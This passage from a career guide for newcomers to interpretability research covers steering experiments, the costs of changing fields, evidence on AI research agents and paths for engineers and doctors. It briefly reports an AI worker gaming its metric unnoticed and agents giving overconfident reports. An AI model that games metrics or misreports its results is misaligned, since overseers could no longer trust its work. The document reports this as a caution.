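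The project also needs a stopping rule. If Spanish activates the feature about as strongly as Portuguese does, the newcomer tries the next candidate, and after three failures chooses another concept. Work stops after 20 hours, whatever the result. Nanda's stricter rule for exploring is to try another approach after two hours without learning anything, and to consider another problem after two or three dead ends.

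Suppose the feature separates the unused texts perfectly, but only three of the 40 steered replies are in Portuguese, compared with two for the best random vector. The hook passed its checks, so the code probably works, but the prediction was wrong, at least for this feature at this strength. An engineer may treat this as a bug and keep changing the strength and layer until Portuguese appears. Trying other settings is reasonable, but the write-up should list every setting tried, and the best one needs a new test on fresh prompts.

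### What changing fields usually costs

Scientists who move away from their usual subject tend to produce less influential work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured this in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they measured the size of a pivot by how much the journals cited in a new paper differed from those the same researcher had cited in recent work. In their latest data, 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots.

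The penalty may be smaller in interpretability. Part of it seems to come from leaving behind expertise, a reputation and a professional network, and few people in a young field have spent decades building these. Journals are also a poor measure of how far a researcher has moved, since many interpretability researchers publish preprints and blog posts. A neuroscientist who applied sparse coding to a language model would appear to have moved a long way despite using a familiar method. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) also questions the use of journals instead of fields, and suggests that the timing of rewards might explain part of the effect.

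But Hill and colleagues also found the penalty in research on COVID-19, a subject nobody had studied before 2020. Virologists and epidemiologists presumably still had a head start, as people who already know machine learning do in interpretability.

Changing fields seems to do less harm to people who move early. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one American university, of which 38.5% were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree. After accounting for grades and other differences, an average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Students who had changed fields also took longer to graduate, but they published about as much as the others and were cited about as often.

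A reference from someone who published in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. It wasn't statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, though it was on two others. The result fits what interpretability employers say about references from people they know. Newcomers can also make the move smaller by keeping a familiar method and changing only what they apply it to.

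### Which skills AI systems now supply

AI agents can do much of the programming in a small project, which helps scientists and mathematicians who have good ideas but program slowly. According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, every researcher and engineer at the company uses AI tools daily.

Agents are also getting good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended machine learning problems, such as selecting training data. The experts and models described each experiment to a separate AI agent, which ran it and reported the results, so neither group wrote experiment code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared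 with $9,123 for the experts'.

The experts were better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. Neither the models' nor the experts' submissions contained truly new methods.

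All eight tasks came with a clear score, which many interpretability questions lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They didn't test whether models can choose which problem to work on.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. But the 77% covers only selected judgements. Researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before the discussions,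 agreement was 53%, barely better than chance.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the models could not discuss their answers. The reply was that this is true, but that adjusting how much a model reasons is a more principled way to give it extra effort. Even so, the low initial agreement suggests that good research judgement is hard to recognise in people too.

Chen and colleagues used automated researchers to look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For seven of the failures, they collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Automated researchers that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

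The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from each result and had about 150 scored methods to choose from, while the people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that people decide how to measure a failure, agents search for methods that reduce it, and people refine the best ones.

Tan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about interpretability. The best of their ten agents scored 93 out of 100 for finding features that distinguish a concept from similar texts, compared with 99 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent scored only 31, compared with 58 for the experts' features. The agents also often misread their own measurements. An engineer who left the Portuguese project to an agent might therefore get a good detector and an overconfident report. Newer models may already do better than those tested,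 which included Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5.

People also have to check what agents did, which can be hard even for someone who knows the task. In one case in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a well-informed researcher missed that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming the metric, which the team discovered when it analysed the logs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can appear to agree with published explanations while deeper problems remain. A mentor judging a newcomer's AI-assisted project should therefore prefer a question without a published answer, and run the code as well as read the write-up. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) also evaluates interpretability research by running its code.

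Hiring managers told MATS that research taste is perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach, and they expected it to become more important. Newer evidence supports only part of this. Models can now choose experiments very well when the goal is clear and easy to score, but they are weaker at judging proposals and deciding what a measurement shows. The managers spoke in late 2025, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

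These changes affect each background differently. When agents write most of the code, engineers lose some of the advantage of writing it quickly, but their skill at finding faults matters more. Mathematicians and theorists will find derivations easier. Someone still has to decide what a method should achieve, and theorists are used to defining success before they begin. Neuroscientists and experimental physicists know to repeat measurements and look for other explanations, which current agents often fail to do. No study has compared people from these fields when they work with AI, so these are inferences, and better models could soon make them wrong.

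### Choosing between research and engineering

According to MATS, safety researchers at the largest AI companies test new ideas, while other staff build the successful ones into products without making the products worse in other ways. Those production jobs require senior engineering skills, and companies often fill them from within. An outside engineer may have a better chance of joining a team that builds tools for researchers.

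After four or five of the short projects, the parts a newcomer kept working on without being asked can help them decide between engineering and research. Someone who made the steering script ten times faster and then lost interest in the replies would probably prefer engineering, while someone who kept thinking of other explanations for the replies would probably prefer research. If the notes on mistakes show that most of a person's wrong conclusions came from bugs, they aren't ready for a large codebase, however much they enjoy programming.

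Experience also limits the choice. A recent mathematics graduate can do a few projects to have some research to show, but these can't replace the five to ten years of software work that Anthropic asks of engineers. An engineer with ten years' experience can apply for engineering jobs now and use the projects to find out whether research would suit them later.

### Starting with little mathematics or programming

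Nanda's month of basics assumes some Python and introductory machine learning, so a medical graduate who has never programmed needs an earlier stage. Nanda and Smith keep the list of requirements short. Besides linear algebra, they ask for basic probability, gradients and the chain rule. Beginners should understand that backpropagation, the calculation used to determine how to adjust each weight during training, is the chain rule applied to many variables.

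For programming, they suggest learning basic Python, doing about the first third of a set of 100 exercises in NumPy (a library for working with arrays of numbers), and fitting a linear regression on a GPU. The last exercise is to complete a partly written version of GPT-2 without copying and pasting. It comes with tests to check the code, and anyone who can finish it basically understands the transformer.

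Nanda and Smith don't say how long this takes. A beginner could set a limit of 300 hours, or about six months at 12 hours a week. If they can't complete the GPT-2 exercise by then without an assistant writing it for them, research management or policy may be a better way into AI safety.

AI assistants make this stage easier, but they also let beginners produce experiments they can't check. Beginners can test themselves by asking an assistant to hide one silent error in a working script, such as steering at the wrong layer, and then trying to find it without help. Someone who can't find an error they know is there is unlikely to notice one the assistant made by accident.

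Medical knowledge is also useful in its own right. A doctor studying an AI system that reads scans may recognise that one of its features corresponds to a real sign of disease, where a machine learning researcher would see only a pattern. Using that knowledge is a more direct route into interpretability than a doctorate in laboratory neuroscience, which could take three to six years and mostly teach techniques for living tissue. The Portuguese project also has a medical version, because Tan and colleagues' concepts include clinical symptom reports and drug dosing. A doctor would be good at writing the control texts, such as passages that mention symptoms without reporting a patient's case.
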